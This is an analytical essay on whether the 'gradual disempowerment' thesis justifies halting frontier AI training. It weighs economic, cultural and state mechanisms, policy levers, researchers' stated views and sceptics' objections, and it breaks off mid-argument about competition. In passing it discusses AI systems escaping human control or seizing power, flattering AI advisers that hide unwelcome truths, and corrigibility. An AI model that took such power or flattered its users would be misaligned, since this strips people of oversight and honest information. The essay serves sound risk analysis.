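# Gradual disempowerment as a reason to halt frontier AI development

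## What is gradual disempowerment, and what would a halt stop?

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and decisions that now require people. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the thesis and gave its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). That July, the same six researchers published a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

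Gradual disempowerment is a process in which people lose influence over society as they hand more of its work to AI systems. A firm might hand its purchasing to an AI system because the system gets better prices than the purchasing department did, and a ministry might do the same with benefit claims. Each step is voluntary and most leave somebody better off, but together they could produce a civilisation that no longer needs people and has stopped responding to them. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe instead involve a decisive event, such as a system far more capable than its makers deceiving them and gaining an advantage that nobody can undo, or a group using AI to build a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end as badly as a takeover, possibly in extinction, and that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.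 They write on the website accompanying their paper that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Whether any of this is a reason to stop training more capable models depends first on how the loss is supposed to come about. The paper breaks the argument into six claims, which in outline are these:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, serve people fairly well at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
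2. Two things keep them in line: what people deliberately do to steer them, and the systems' need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
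6. If several of them go wrong together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit control is deliberate steering through voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their work, thought or consent. A company needs customers with wages to spend, and a general planning a coup needs soldiers who will obey. These dependencies act as safeguards, though nobody designed them to, and Kulveit and colleagues believe they do more than elections and boycotts to keep societies tolerable.

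*Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that implicit alignment is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. This is fair, but it makes the thesis hard to test. Many regimes have murdered their own citizens, but all of them still ran on human labour, which left people some leverage, and those that could not meet basic needs tended to collapse. No recorded state or economy could do without its people altogether, so the evidence has to come from partial cases.

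### Economies

Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and payment for labour is about 60%. People supply most of the work and most of the demand, and they can buy things mainly because they are paid to work. If AI does the work instead, the pay goes to whoever owns the AI. Unless governments redistribute income on a scale nobody has tried, households lose their spending power along with their wages, and producers have less reason to make what households want.

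Explicit control weakens at the same time. A strike costs a company little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott costs it even less if the boycotters have little to spend. If an industry is so harmful that decent people refuse to work in it, companies can use AI instead.

Earlier machines did not have this effect, according to the paper, because each automated something narrow and left people to move on to more complex work. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sums are worth doing. AI can increasingly do both. Firms then have several reasons to hand over more than they might like. A competitor that lets AI choose suppliers and investments will move faster than one whose managers check every choice. A trained model can be copied for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety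 rules for people, and face few equivalents for software. Even before the technology arrives, young people who expect AI to do a job in ten years have less reason to study for it, so the supply of skilled people shrinks.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how individuals use AI chatbots, argues that workers compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents working alone.

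A clerk, in other words, is likelier to lose work first to another clerk who uses AI well.

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as having stayed near 60% for over a century, but that claim no longer fits recent US data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers in businesses outside farming received 52.8% of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, noted that the same series stood at 63.9% in early 2000. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) used a different measure, which counts pay and benefits against all domestic income, and found that 2026 was on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. These measures cover different parts of the economy, so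 they are not directly comparable with each other or with the paper's 60%.

The share has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes, so it would be a mistake to read the fall as gradual disempowerment already under way. If wages help tie an economy to its people, that tie was loosening well before AI could do office work, for reasons that a halt to AI training would not address.

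Consumer spending's share of US GDP has also changed. It was 74% in 1929, 62.7% in 1941 and less than 54% in 1942, when the government was buying for a war, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025). So an economy can turn away from consumers quickly when someone else does the buying. The US economy later turned back to consumers, but the wartime buyer was a government that needed its citizens to fight and work.

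### Cultures

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory to describe culture, in which they include beliefs and habits as well as art and media. Ideas and practices compete to spread, some by helping the people who adopt them, as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes does, and others by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined every community that held it would run out of believers. This has roughly limited how harmful a culture can get.

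AI can now write a song, choose who hears it and discuss it with them afterwards. Once AI does much of the creating and selecting of culture, an idea can spread because AI systems find it easy to process and pass on, whether or not it benefits people. The paper's example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight and this is only an anecdote, but it shows that a cultural pattern can pass from a model to the public and back into later models.

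A separate worry is that AI could test new forms of persuasion faster than people learn to resist them. People learned only slowly to distrust spam and, to some extent, social media feeds. They also have ordinary reasons to welcome AI into their lives, since patience and affection are scarce and an AI companion offers both at any hour. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, avoiding it becomes lonelier.

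### States

A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need, more than goodwill, pushed states to educate people and give them political rights. This need also restrains autocrats, since even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people who might refuse an order.

AI could weaken each of these dependencies. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do much of the work of police and soldiers, and could let a government stop a protest before it forms. AI that drafts and interprets legislation could make the law too complex for citizens to use without help. Governments have strong motives to accept these changes. Their rivals are making them, AI saves money, and an AI official does not take bribes or build a faction.

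The closest thing to a historical test is the rentier state, which is funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, traces the modern use of the term to Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive substantial payments from foreigners. In 1987 Beblawi narrowed it to states where the money comes from abroad and goes straight to the state, and where only a few people help generate it. Both argued that a government that does not need to tax has less need to answer to anyone.

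The evidence mostly supports them. Ross found that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960, and cites a pooled analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies in which oil had a clear negative effect on democracy. However, Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time instead of comparing them with each other, and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy. Ross responds by pointing to several later studies that also allow for fixed differences between countries and still find the effect. Prichard's work is the most relevant to AI because it tests where a government's revenue comes from, whereas most earlier studies used resource income as a stand-in. It also supports the existence of a political resource curse.

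In Ross's review, oil's most reliable effect is to keep autocracies from becoming democracies. The evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies is weaker, and researchers disagree about the mechanism. So the rentier analogy gives good reason to worry about people who already live under autocrats, but less reason to expect an established democracy to decay. The analogy is also loose because much AI income would come from domestic companies rather than foreign buyers. In another respect it is too mild, because oil money replaces taxpayers, while AI might also replace the soldiers and clerks an oil-rich ruler still needs.

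### Why the systems may not rescue one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system can corrupt another just as well as correct it. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can also influence governments and public opinion. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape legislation and public attitudes. A company that gains from replacing people with AI can do the same, and the more people it replaces, the more money it has for this.

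"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that redistribution, the obvious remedy for lost wages, would shift the problem onto the state. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen a comfortable income, households can keep spending. But the government, which used to depend on its citizens for taxes, now supports them. It has to keep the economy in line with human interests just as its own reasons for serving people are weakening. Other remedies carry similar risks. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read, and a state that answers more directly to voters is more exposed to whatever has been shaping their opinions.

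This shows that redistribution carries a risk, but not that it fails. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, and politicians do not ignore them. But those countries still need everybody else's work and taxes, so pensioners are a weak test of what would happen if they did not.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence while staying rich. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which human incomes hold up or even grow while the human share of wealth and decision-making shrinks towards zero. Their cultural parallel is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and networks are in some ways livelier than ever but who are marginal in the states they live in. In politics, people would still vote, but AI systems would write the laws and carry them out.

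Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. This might happen because AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, or because markets stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. An economy could move from relative to absolute disempowerment without much warning. For example, in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before automation is complete.

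Kulveit and colleagues count even a prosperous version of disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use its resources for ends it chooses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Under that test, a society that depends on AI for nearly everything is not permanently disempowered if it can still change the arrangement.

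Parts of the argument are older than the 2025 paper. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a world that goes "out with a whimper" as AI optimises what people can measure, such as profit or reported crime, at the expense of what they care about. But Christiano was describing what follows if researchers fail to make AI try to do what people want, and added in the comments that an outright takeover would probably come soon afterwards. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) imagined a "production web" of automated mining, construction and freight companies that trade with one another until they need nothing from people, and eventually use up the water and farmland that people depend on. In their analysis, one step towards this outcome is that humans cannot agree on when, or by how much, to slow the technology down.

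### Four points at which policy can act

For an AI system to settle claims at an insurance company, a manufacturer has to make the chips, a developer has to train a model on them, somebody has to make the model available, and the insurer has to let the model decide. Governments can intervene at any of these four steps.

Chip production comes first, and because AI needs specialised hardware both to train new models and to run finished ones, limiting it would eventually restrict both. Training produces the model. Deployment makes a trained model available for use, either by selling access to it or by publishing its parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Delegation is letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make. The insurer might deploy a model for years to advise its claims staff without delegating any decisions to it. Delegation begins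 when the model can refuse a claim without an employee's agreement.

A halt is an enforced stop, with no set end date, to training models more capable than those that exist. A pause is an enforced stop meant to end after a set time or when stated conditions are met. A slowdown lets training continue at a lower pace, for example by capping how much computing power developers may add each year, so more capable models still arrive, but later. A delegation limit is a rule on what AI may decide, own or do without a person, whatever model is used.

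| Measure | Where it acts | What it would change for the insurer | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training | No model more capable than today's comes on the market | Use of existing models, including for decisions people now make |
| Pause | Training | The same, until the time runs out or the conditions are met | The same, with more capable models to follow afterwards |
| Slowdown | Training | More capable models arrive later | Use of existing models, and of each new one as it appears |
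| Delegation limit | Delegation | A person must, say, approve every refused claim | Chip-making, training, and the use of AI as an adviser |

None of the three measures on training would switch off AI systems already in use. A halt would not by itself limit chip production either, and chips that developers now use for training could run more copies of existing models. A government could also limit chips or deployment, but those would be separate policies with their own drawbacks and enforcement problems.

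To limit excessive AI influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own. These mainly restrict what people delegate to AI, and delegation is what causes the disempowerment they describe. Wages fall when employers give work to AI, and a ruler stops needing officials when AI does their jobs. Training a model would not disempower anyone if nobody used it.

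Training still matters because it determines which AI systems are available to delegate to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-risk scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share, and a halt would interrupt that progress. But the 2025 paper describes AI as both advancing and spreading, and a halt would directly affect only the advance. The insurer could keep replacing claims staff if existing models could do their work, but it could not hand over jobs that required a more capable model.

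## Who calls for a halt on this ground, and how does the argument run?

*Gradual Disempowerment* does not call for a halt. Kulveit and colleagues recommend four kinds of work: measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's control over their institutions, and finding out how a civilisation of people and AI systems could keep serving people. Their conclusion favours "carefully moderating the growth of influence from AI", so that humanity can have the benefits while managing the risk. Stopping the training of more capable models would be one way to moderate that growth.

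Kulveit and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about the limits on AI influence they do propose, and expect them to serve mostly as "stopgaps" on the way to something more robust. A limit on AI usually means giving up something valuable, and the more a company loses by complying, the more it gains by getting round the limit. Limits also work badly if only some countries adopt them. A country that held back from AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be the ones whose people had the least say.

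The paper's doubts about milder limits also apply to a halt, unless a halt is easier to enforce. Both mean giving up something valuable, and both work badly if only some countries join. The doubts therefore don't justify a halt by themselves, even though a stopgap is a poor answer to a permanent loss.

### What the authors have said since

David Krueger has gone much further than the paper. He runs Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI's risks, and is a professor at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In January Krueger (2026) called for "an international ban on the development of more powerful AI systems", arguing that other measures could reduce the risk of extinction but not to an acceptable level. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. He argues that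 it could happen because an AI system quickly escapes human control or because people gradually lose control, and cites the 2025 paper for the gradual route.

Krueger gives a single estimate for both routes, so it is hard to tell whether he would want a ban if he feared only the gradual one. Two conversations with him from April and June 2026, published in Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, suggest that he takes the gradual route seriously in its own right. He complains that people who work on AI safety think almost entirely about AI systems going rogue, while he thinks the underlying problem is more likely to be social than technical. He sums up the social problem as "adopt or die". He expects the people who hand most of their decisions to AI to make the most money, but not to really control it, because their AI will decide how to spend it.

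In these interviews, Krueger also proposes more than a halt to training. He would get rid of the giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the advanced techniques for manufacturing them, but leave people their ordinary computers and phones. This would take away much of the AI that people already use and limit the spread of existing models, which could continue under a halt to training alone. Some models would still be usable because they can run on personal computers.

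David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is much less enthusiastic. In August 2025 he discussed the paper with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The interviewer asked about delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. Duvenaud said a delay would be good if everyone could coordinate on it, but he thought it only barely beneficial on balance and not very feasible. He mainly worried that governments would end up absorbing private companies' efforts into their own programmes. If somebody with no interest in safety or the public good then captured such a programme, he thought the damage would be harder to undo than a company's mistakes. In what he called the Kickstarter spirit, he said he would back a delay if everybody else did.

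Both men want more time, but they disagree, in large part because they view governments differently. Krueger points out that governments could pause or eliminate chips and data centres because few actors control them. Duvenaud fears what governments would do with AI once nobody else was building it.

The views of the other four authors, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and Deger Turan, are less clear. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that "we've all agreed" to make a habit of saying that a coordinated delay in building much more powerful, superhuman systems would be a good thing. He said this just after describing Krueger's habit of wearing "Just don't build AGI" T-shirts to a leading AI conference, so "we" probably means Duvenaud and all his co-authors. But he did not name them, and his remark is only second-hand evidence of what each of them thinks. Agreeing that a delay would be good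 if everyone took part is also a much weaker position than campaigning for a ban.

### Other people who reach a similar conclusion

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, addresses the question in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He uses "handoverism" for the idea that people should plan to let AI systems take control. He concludes that every alternative to this either involves something worse or would fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

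This is close to the argument from gradual disempowerment, but Mowshowitz objects to superintelligence, not to AI making some decisions, and mentions using an AI coding agent while writing the post. Someone could agree with the whole argument and still allow developers to train models somewhat better than today's, which a halt as defined here would forbid. Mowshowitz also says it would be really good if somebody came up with a better plan, so the case rests on a lack of alternatives.

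In the same post, Mowshowitz discusses a more hopeful proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people use AI to monitor other AI and well-behaved systems stay ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz says that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked for something weaker. In June 2026, as Quartz reported, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote for the company that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. (Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.) Their immediate concern was AI that can design its own successors. They wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop together, with each able to check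 that the others had stopped. They did not offer to have Anthropic stop alone, since that would only change which company was in the lead.

The mention of societal structures matters because alignment research alone would not address the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Laws, schools and tax systems might also need time to adapt. But Anthropic wants the ability to pause temporarily if enough others agree, and has not said that it wants to halt development.

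The campaign group PauseAI US is a coalition of people with many motives, so its support for a pause is weak evidence that the gradual disempowerment argument persuades people.

### Five premises

These statements mostly consist of a conclusion and a reason or two. To get all the way from gradual disempowerment to a halt, somebody needs roughly the following:

1. The threat is real, and is not just an AI takeover under another name.
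2. A halt would slow it.
3. Lesser limits, such as rules on what AI may decide, would fail.
4. A halt would not cost people more influence than it saves.
5. A halt would have a use and an end.

The first premise matters because a well-known case for stopping AI development already rests on the fear that AI will turn on people. If gradual disempowerment happened only when AI systems disobeyed, it would add nothing to that case. But Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people will most likely lose influence gradually for a while, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, and then lose the rest in a coup or some other fast takeover. If he is right, the gradual process is real, but much of the danger is that it makes a sudden takeover easier.

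In the same interview Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values is gone. The interviewer had asked him to split the risk between sudden and gradual loss of control, but he gave a single number, so it is not an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone. The number also depends heavily on his values, and two people who expect exactly the same events could give very different figures. Duvenaud said his own would fall to perhaps 5–10% if he thought that a future of flourishing competition was good in itself, whoever won.

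The argument depends heavily on the second premise, because a halt restricts training and not delegation. The people quoted above have done little to support that premise. Anthropic hopes that societal structures could catch up during a pause, which assumes that the main difficulty is how fast the most capable models improve. If the difficulty is instead how fast companies and ministries adopt existing models, institutions would still have to adapt to continuing change during a pause. Krueger's plan to remove the hardware makes the premise much easier to defend, but anyone who relies on that plan must also defend removing data centres.

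Krueger grants that limits short of a halt may reduce the risk, but says the remaining risk would be too high. How much risk is too much is partly a judgement about what people should be willing to give up, so two people could agree on the effects of a limit on delegation and disagree about whether it had "failed". Krueger objects more specifically to rules that keep a person involved in each decision, because enforcing them would take unprecedented surveillance.

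The fourth premise is awkward for anyone who worries about governments that no longer need their citizens, because governments would have to enforce a halt. Mattila, who describes himself as wary of political intervention, objects that controls on AI would give the state extraordinary authority over information and private business. Duvenaud's narrower and perhaps more troubling worry is that a government could stop the companies but keep developing AI itself. It could then end up with the most capable AI and no competitors, which is close to what a halt was supposed to prevent.

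Krueger told Mattila that he wants a halt to allow time to work out the technical and social questions properly, instead of throwing something together and hoping it works. He said the technical problems could well take decades, and might be effectively unsolvable for the kind of AI that developers now build. The social questions are less well defined. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of how highly capable AI could fit into society while people kept meaningful influence. Duvenaud helped organise a conference in 2025 on whether any good long-term arrangement exists after AGI, and told 80,000 Hours that there were "no slam dunks", though he saw the beginnings of a field.

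The research that a halt is meant to make time for has barely begun, and nobody can say how long it would take. That makes time valuable, but it also makes it hard to say when the halt would end. Someone willing to stop permanently could drop the last premise, but Krueger, at least, presents the halt as a period to be used for something.

How strong this argument needs to be depends on who is making it. Someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely needs the five premises to justify a halt by themselves. Krueger also fears a takeover, so for him the gradual route only has to add to a case he already finds convincing, which it can do even if it would be too weak alone. For instance, someone who was fairly worried about takeover but expected researchers to solve alignment in time might support a halt after concluding that solving alignment would not be enough.

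### Why act early?

Someone could accept all five premises and still prefer to delay a halt until people were plainly losing influence. Supporters of a halt usually answer that by then people's votes, strikes and refusals to cooperate would have less effect.

Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours an example from Canada. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lorry drivers who objected to a vaccine requirement for crossing the US border drove to the capital and stayed for weeks, sounding their horns. They had lorries to protest with because the economy needed drivers. Duvenaud said that "no one will have big trucks" in a future where goods move without drivers.

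He also described a race between two trends. People now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating across countries. As AI improves, their influence will shrink while the means of coordination get better, for example through AI systems that rival states could both inspect and trust to enforce an agreement. By the time global coordination becomes possible, people may no longer have much say in it. This is a good reason to care about timing, but it does not clearly favour a halt, because if better coordination depends on more capable AI, a halt would delay that coordination as well as the loss of influence.

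Krueger also urges haste because there may eventually be nothing obvious to switch off. He asked Mattila to picture AI and robots doing everything from digging up ore to designing and building more robots, with the work spread over perhaps fifty profitable companies. He compares this to fossil fuels. Nothing physically prevents people from giving them up, but doing so would require a great many people to act together against their immediate interests.

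The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point about early choices in 2002. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he wrote that even a long, slow decline could matter for policy immediately, because near-term choices may determine whether it happens. More recently, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reported researchers' view that the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now.

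The argument from timing supports acting soon, but a halt is only one way to do that. If the worry is that people will lose their leverage as AI takes their jobs, a law passed today that kept people in the most important jobs would also protect that leverage. The case for a halt in particular also needs the second and third premises.

### Does a slow process leave time to correct course?

A serious objection to this whole argument is that a slow disaster is no reason to panic, because people who lose influence over many years can see it happening and change their minds. It makes more sense to stop well short of a sudden takeover, which would give nobody a second chance. If the loss is gradual, a government could let AI decide benefit claims in one region, find that officials no longer understood the decisions, and put people back in charge before any other region copied it. Policy could then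 respond to harms that had occurred, whereas a halt now would rest on guesses about which harms are coming.

Delaying a halt would also have large benefits. Duvenaud, who is not an optimist, told 80,000 Hours that the short run would probably look very good for the average person, with cheaper goods and better services. He thinks there might even be a long period when people have little power but nobody has much reason to take more from them. The frightening part comes later, when the machine economy has doubled enough times for land or energy to run short. In the meantime, AI could warn people about policies that would take away their influence, which Duvenaud calls the biggest reason for hope. After a halt, people would have to rely for this advice on models no better than today's.

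This suggests that the thesis supports continuing AI development with care. The paper's conclusion, which discusses moderating AI's influence and capturing the benefits, is closer to that position than to Krueger's proposed ban.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because trouble in one societal system spreads to the others that might have corrected it. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they may have lost the power to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that some of the harms may be hard even to recognise in advance.

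Duvenaud thinks this problem of recognition is severe. A person who relies on AI to make better decisions may be gaining power or losing it, and in the early stages the two look much alike. He compares people to a turkey that is fed every day and takes each meal as further evidence that the farmer cares about its welfare.

Even a clear warning might not help. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that nearly everyone agrees the COVID-19 pandemic went badly, but half of them blame the authorities for doing too little and the other half for doing too much. An AI scandal could divide people in the same way. He expects politicians to promise to keep people in charge, then find they have no workable way to slow automation, even if voters keep asking for it.

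The interviewer pressed Duvenaud on why humanity would fail to stop something that took years to develop. His best example was the heads of the AI companies. They became convinced that AI might destroy humanity, and each concluded that the way to have any influence over it was to build it too. He also mentioned the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. They still missed out on most of the new wealth, and his understanding is that they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

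These examples show that people can see a change coming and fail to stop it, but they are weaker evidence that a whole population would fail. The company heads were rivals who each stood to gain from joining the race. The aristocrats were a small minority, and many other people had good reasons to let them decline. If AI threatened the livelihoods of most voters at once, a much larger group would want to stop it, and for some time they would still have votes, savings and jobs that employers needed them to do.

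Gradual disempowerment could still happen quickly. In the paper's title, "gradual" contrasts with a sudden takeover, and a process with no single decisive moment can still be fast. Krueger told Mattila that he expects superhuman AI within about four years, and superhuman robots perhaps four years after that or sooner. Kulveit and colleagues quote an estimate by Andrew Critch, co-author of the "production web" scenario, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. Critch put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These are personal guesses, but if they are even roughly right, governments would have about as long to correct course as they often take to plan and build a railway.

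The reply therefore depends on its assumption about speed. People would have to notice the problem and agree on what to do before they lost the power to do it, and nobody has measured how quickly either would happen. Anthropic's proposal is one way to hedge. Clark told CNN, as Quartz reported, that AI development is like a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Governments could build the brake now, by working out how to verify a pause, and decide whether to use it when they know more. But unless they agreed beforehand on what would trigger a pause, the decision would fall to people who might already have lost some of their leverage.

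Supporters of an early halt can add that halting unnecessarily is a smaller mistake than waiting too long. Governments can lift an unnecessary halt after the world has lost some years of progress, but people who wait too long may never get their influence back. This argument is strong as long as governments could and would lift the halt. Duvenaud fears that a government programme could be captured, in which case they might not lift it, and the attempt to preserve people's influence could itself be hard to reverse.

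## Would people still lose influence if AI systems did what they were asked?

Some AI safety researchers doubt the first premise, that gradual disempowerment is a danger of its own. They argue that if AI systems do what their owners ask, an owner who worries about losing control can ask an AI where things are heading, get an honest answer and change course. If the systems don't do what they're asked, the danger is, in their view, the familiar one of AI working against people.

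The essay *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* predicts that gradual disempowerment will be the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people would keep voluntarily giving AI more power. Sceptics ask why people with obedient AI would let that happen.

People disagree partly because they mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks people could lose their influence even with AI like that. He accepts that people would keep their influence if "aligned" meant that AI carries out what all of humanity would want on reflection. But that definition assumes that nearly everything has already been solved, so the first one is more useful here.

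### Would owners stay in charge?

The sceptics accept that AI could eliminate wages, but they argue that people as a group would not be poor, because people own the companies and the land. If AI does all the work and earns nothing, all income goes to human owners. If the law allowed AI systems to earn wages, developers could make so many copies that those wages would fall towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax what remained. Owners would not need to understand the new economy, because an AI could invest for them.

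Kulveit replies that property is only as safe as the state that enforces property rights. This is already true, but a worker who loses all her savings today can still earn a living. In an economy without wages, everybody would be in the position of a pensioner, who may have nothing left if she loses her pension. Kulveit also doubts that ordinary investors could keep up with such a rapidly changing economy. For years, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in the leading AI companies, which were private, and even an excellent AI adviser could not have changed that.

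However, the example of private companies supports the sceptics at least as much. The rules on who could invest would have excluded an AI investor too, and the gains went to the people who were allowed to buy. Wealth moved towards a smaller group of people rather than to AI systems.

A government could try to spread ownership more widely by taxing AI companies and giving every citizen a sum to invest. Citizens could spend only the returns, which would give them an income that did not depend on a new budget every year. But the government could still take their money once it no longer needed their work.

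People can also own something without controlling it. Kulveit traces Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to customs offices of about the 13th century. The king then had a good deal of say over what they collected and could spend the money. The revenue is still nominally the king's, but he has no say in it.

### Kings and aristocrats

Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, quotes Duvenaud asking how a king who starts out owning everything and holding absolute power ends up as a figurehead with hardly any room to manoeuvre. Duvenaud also gives the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land but missed out on most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Both kings and aristocrats declined, so property and good connections were not enough to keep them powerful.

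Kings are a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to kings who refused. If AI followed this pattern, AI systems would seize some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to a takeover than to anything in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Medieval kings had also depended heavily on their nobles, so they had less power to lose than their titles suggest.

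The aristocrats are a better comparison because they lost influence without anyone seizing their estates. New wealth came from factories, and they owned too little of it. But other people owned the factories, so the comparison shows only that one group of people can lose influence while another gains it. It would apply to humanity as a whole only if AI systems came to own the new wealth themselves, or to control it so completely that the human owners didn't matter. In the second case, the owners would be like a king who signs whatever his ministers give him. It is harder to say whether shareholders would end up like that, since most shareholders today have little idea what their companies are doing and still get their dividends.

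### Who asks the AI for advice?

The sceptics rely heavily on AI advice. If some way of running a government or a company would leave everyone powerless, they expect us to ask AI about it beforehand, learn of the danger and do something else. Kulveit responds by asking who "we" are.

Individuals mostly do not build AI or decide how governments use it. A ministry's AI would work for the ministry. Kulveit thinks this leaves two uncomfortable possibilities. If the US government's AI serves the government as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they had no real part in. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to fight. He also thinks leaders have less freedom than they appear to. A chief executive, for example, gets money and status from the company and in return spends most of the day doing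 what the company needs.

He imagines a citizen asking a wise and helpful AI whether people are losing their influence. The AI agrees that they are, and that only a massive reform of government would stop it. It can't help destabilise the government because that would be illegal, so it offers advice on mental health instead.

The argument that people would lose influence even if AI systems did what they were asked is much stronger for ordinary citizens than for the people at the top. Directors and ministers have selfish reasons to keep their positions, and they don't need an agreement with others to avoid giving them up. If a proposed reorganisation would leave the board with no control over the company, the board can vote against it. A president with truthful AI advisers would presumably notice that he was becoming a figurehead, and would mind.

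People might still lose influence if they don't want truthful advisers. An AI that follows its user's wishes will also follow the wish not to hear something unpleasant, and companies may find that flattering AI sells better. Foresight may also have to be widespread to do any good. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, US rules hindered testing for the virus. If half the officials involved had asked an AI how to allow the tests, and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the rules and avoid embarrassment, testing might still have been illegal even though every AI did what it was asked.

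A related proposal is to make AI corrigible, meaning that it lets the people in charge correct it or switch it off. This would help a great deal with mistakes that those people notice and want to fix. It would help less if they were content with what was happening. An AI that tried to make them wiser would be steering them, which corrigibility is supposed to rule out.

### Does competition force people out?

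Defenders of the thesis also reply that people may see the danger but be unable to avoid it without losing to rivals. Suppose two teams of people and AI are competing. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, provided that its people stay in charge. If that condition makes Team B any less powerful, Team A wins, and Team A's people may no longer be running it.

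Sceptics question how much of a disadvantage a company would face by keeping its AI under human control. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are racing, and B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months ahead of A to three months behind, so B wins half the time. If B already has aligned AI, that AI can pursue power as ruthlessly as A's does and let B's owners decide how to use the power it gains, so B's chances of winning hardly change.

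If B's AI is not yet aligned, B has to stop and work on it. Say this takes a month and succeeds half the time. B now needs to have started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and the work also has to succeed:

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

B's chance of winning with its people in control has dropped from one in two to one in six. That is a terrible result, but it comes from a failure to align AI, which is the second case in the dilemma.

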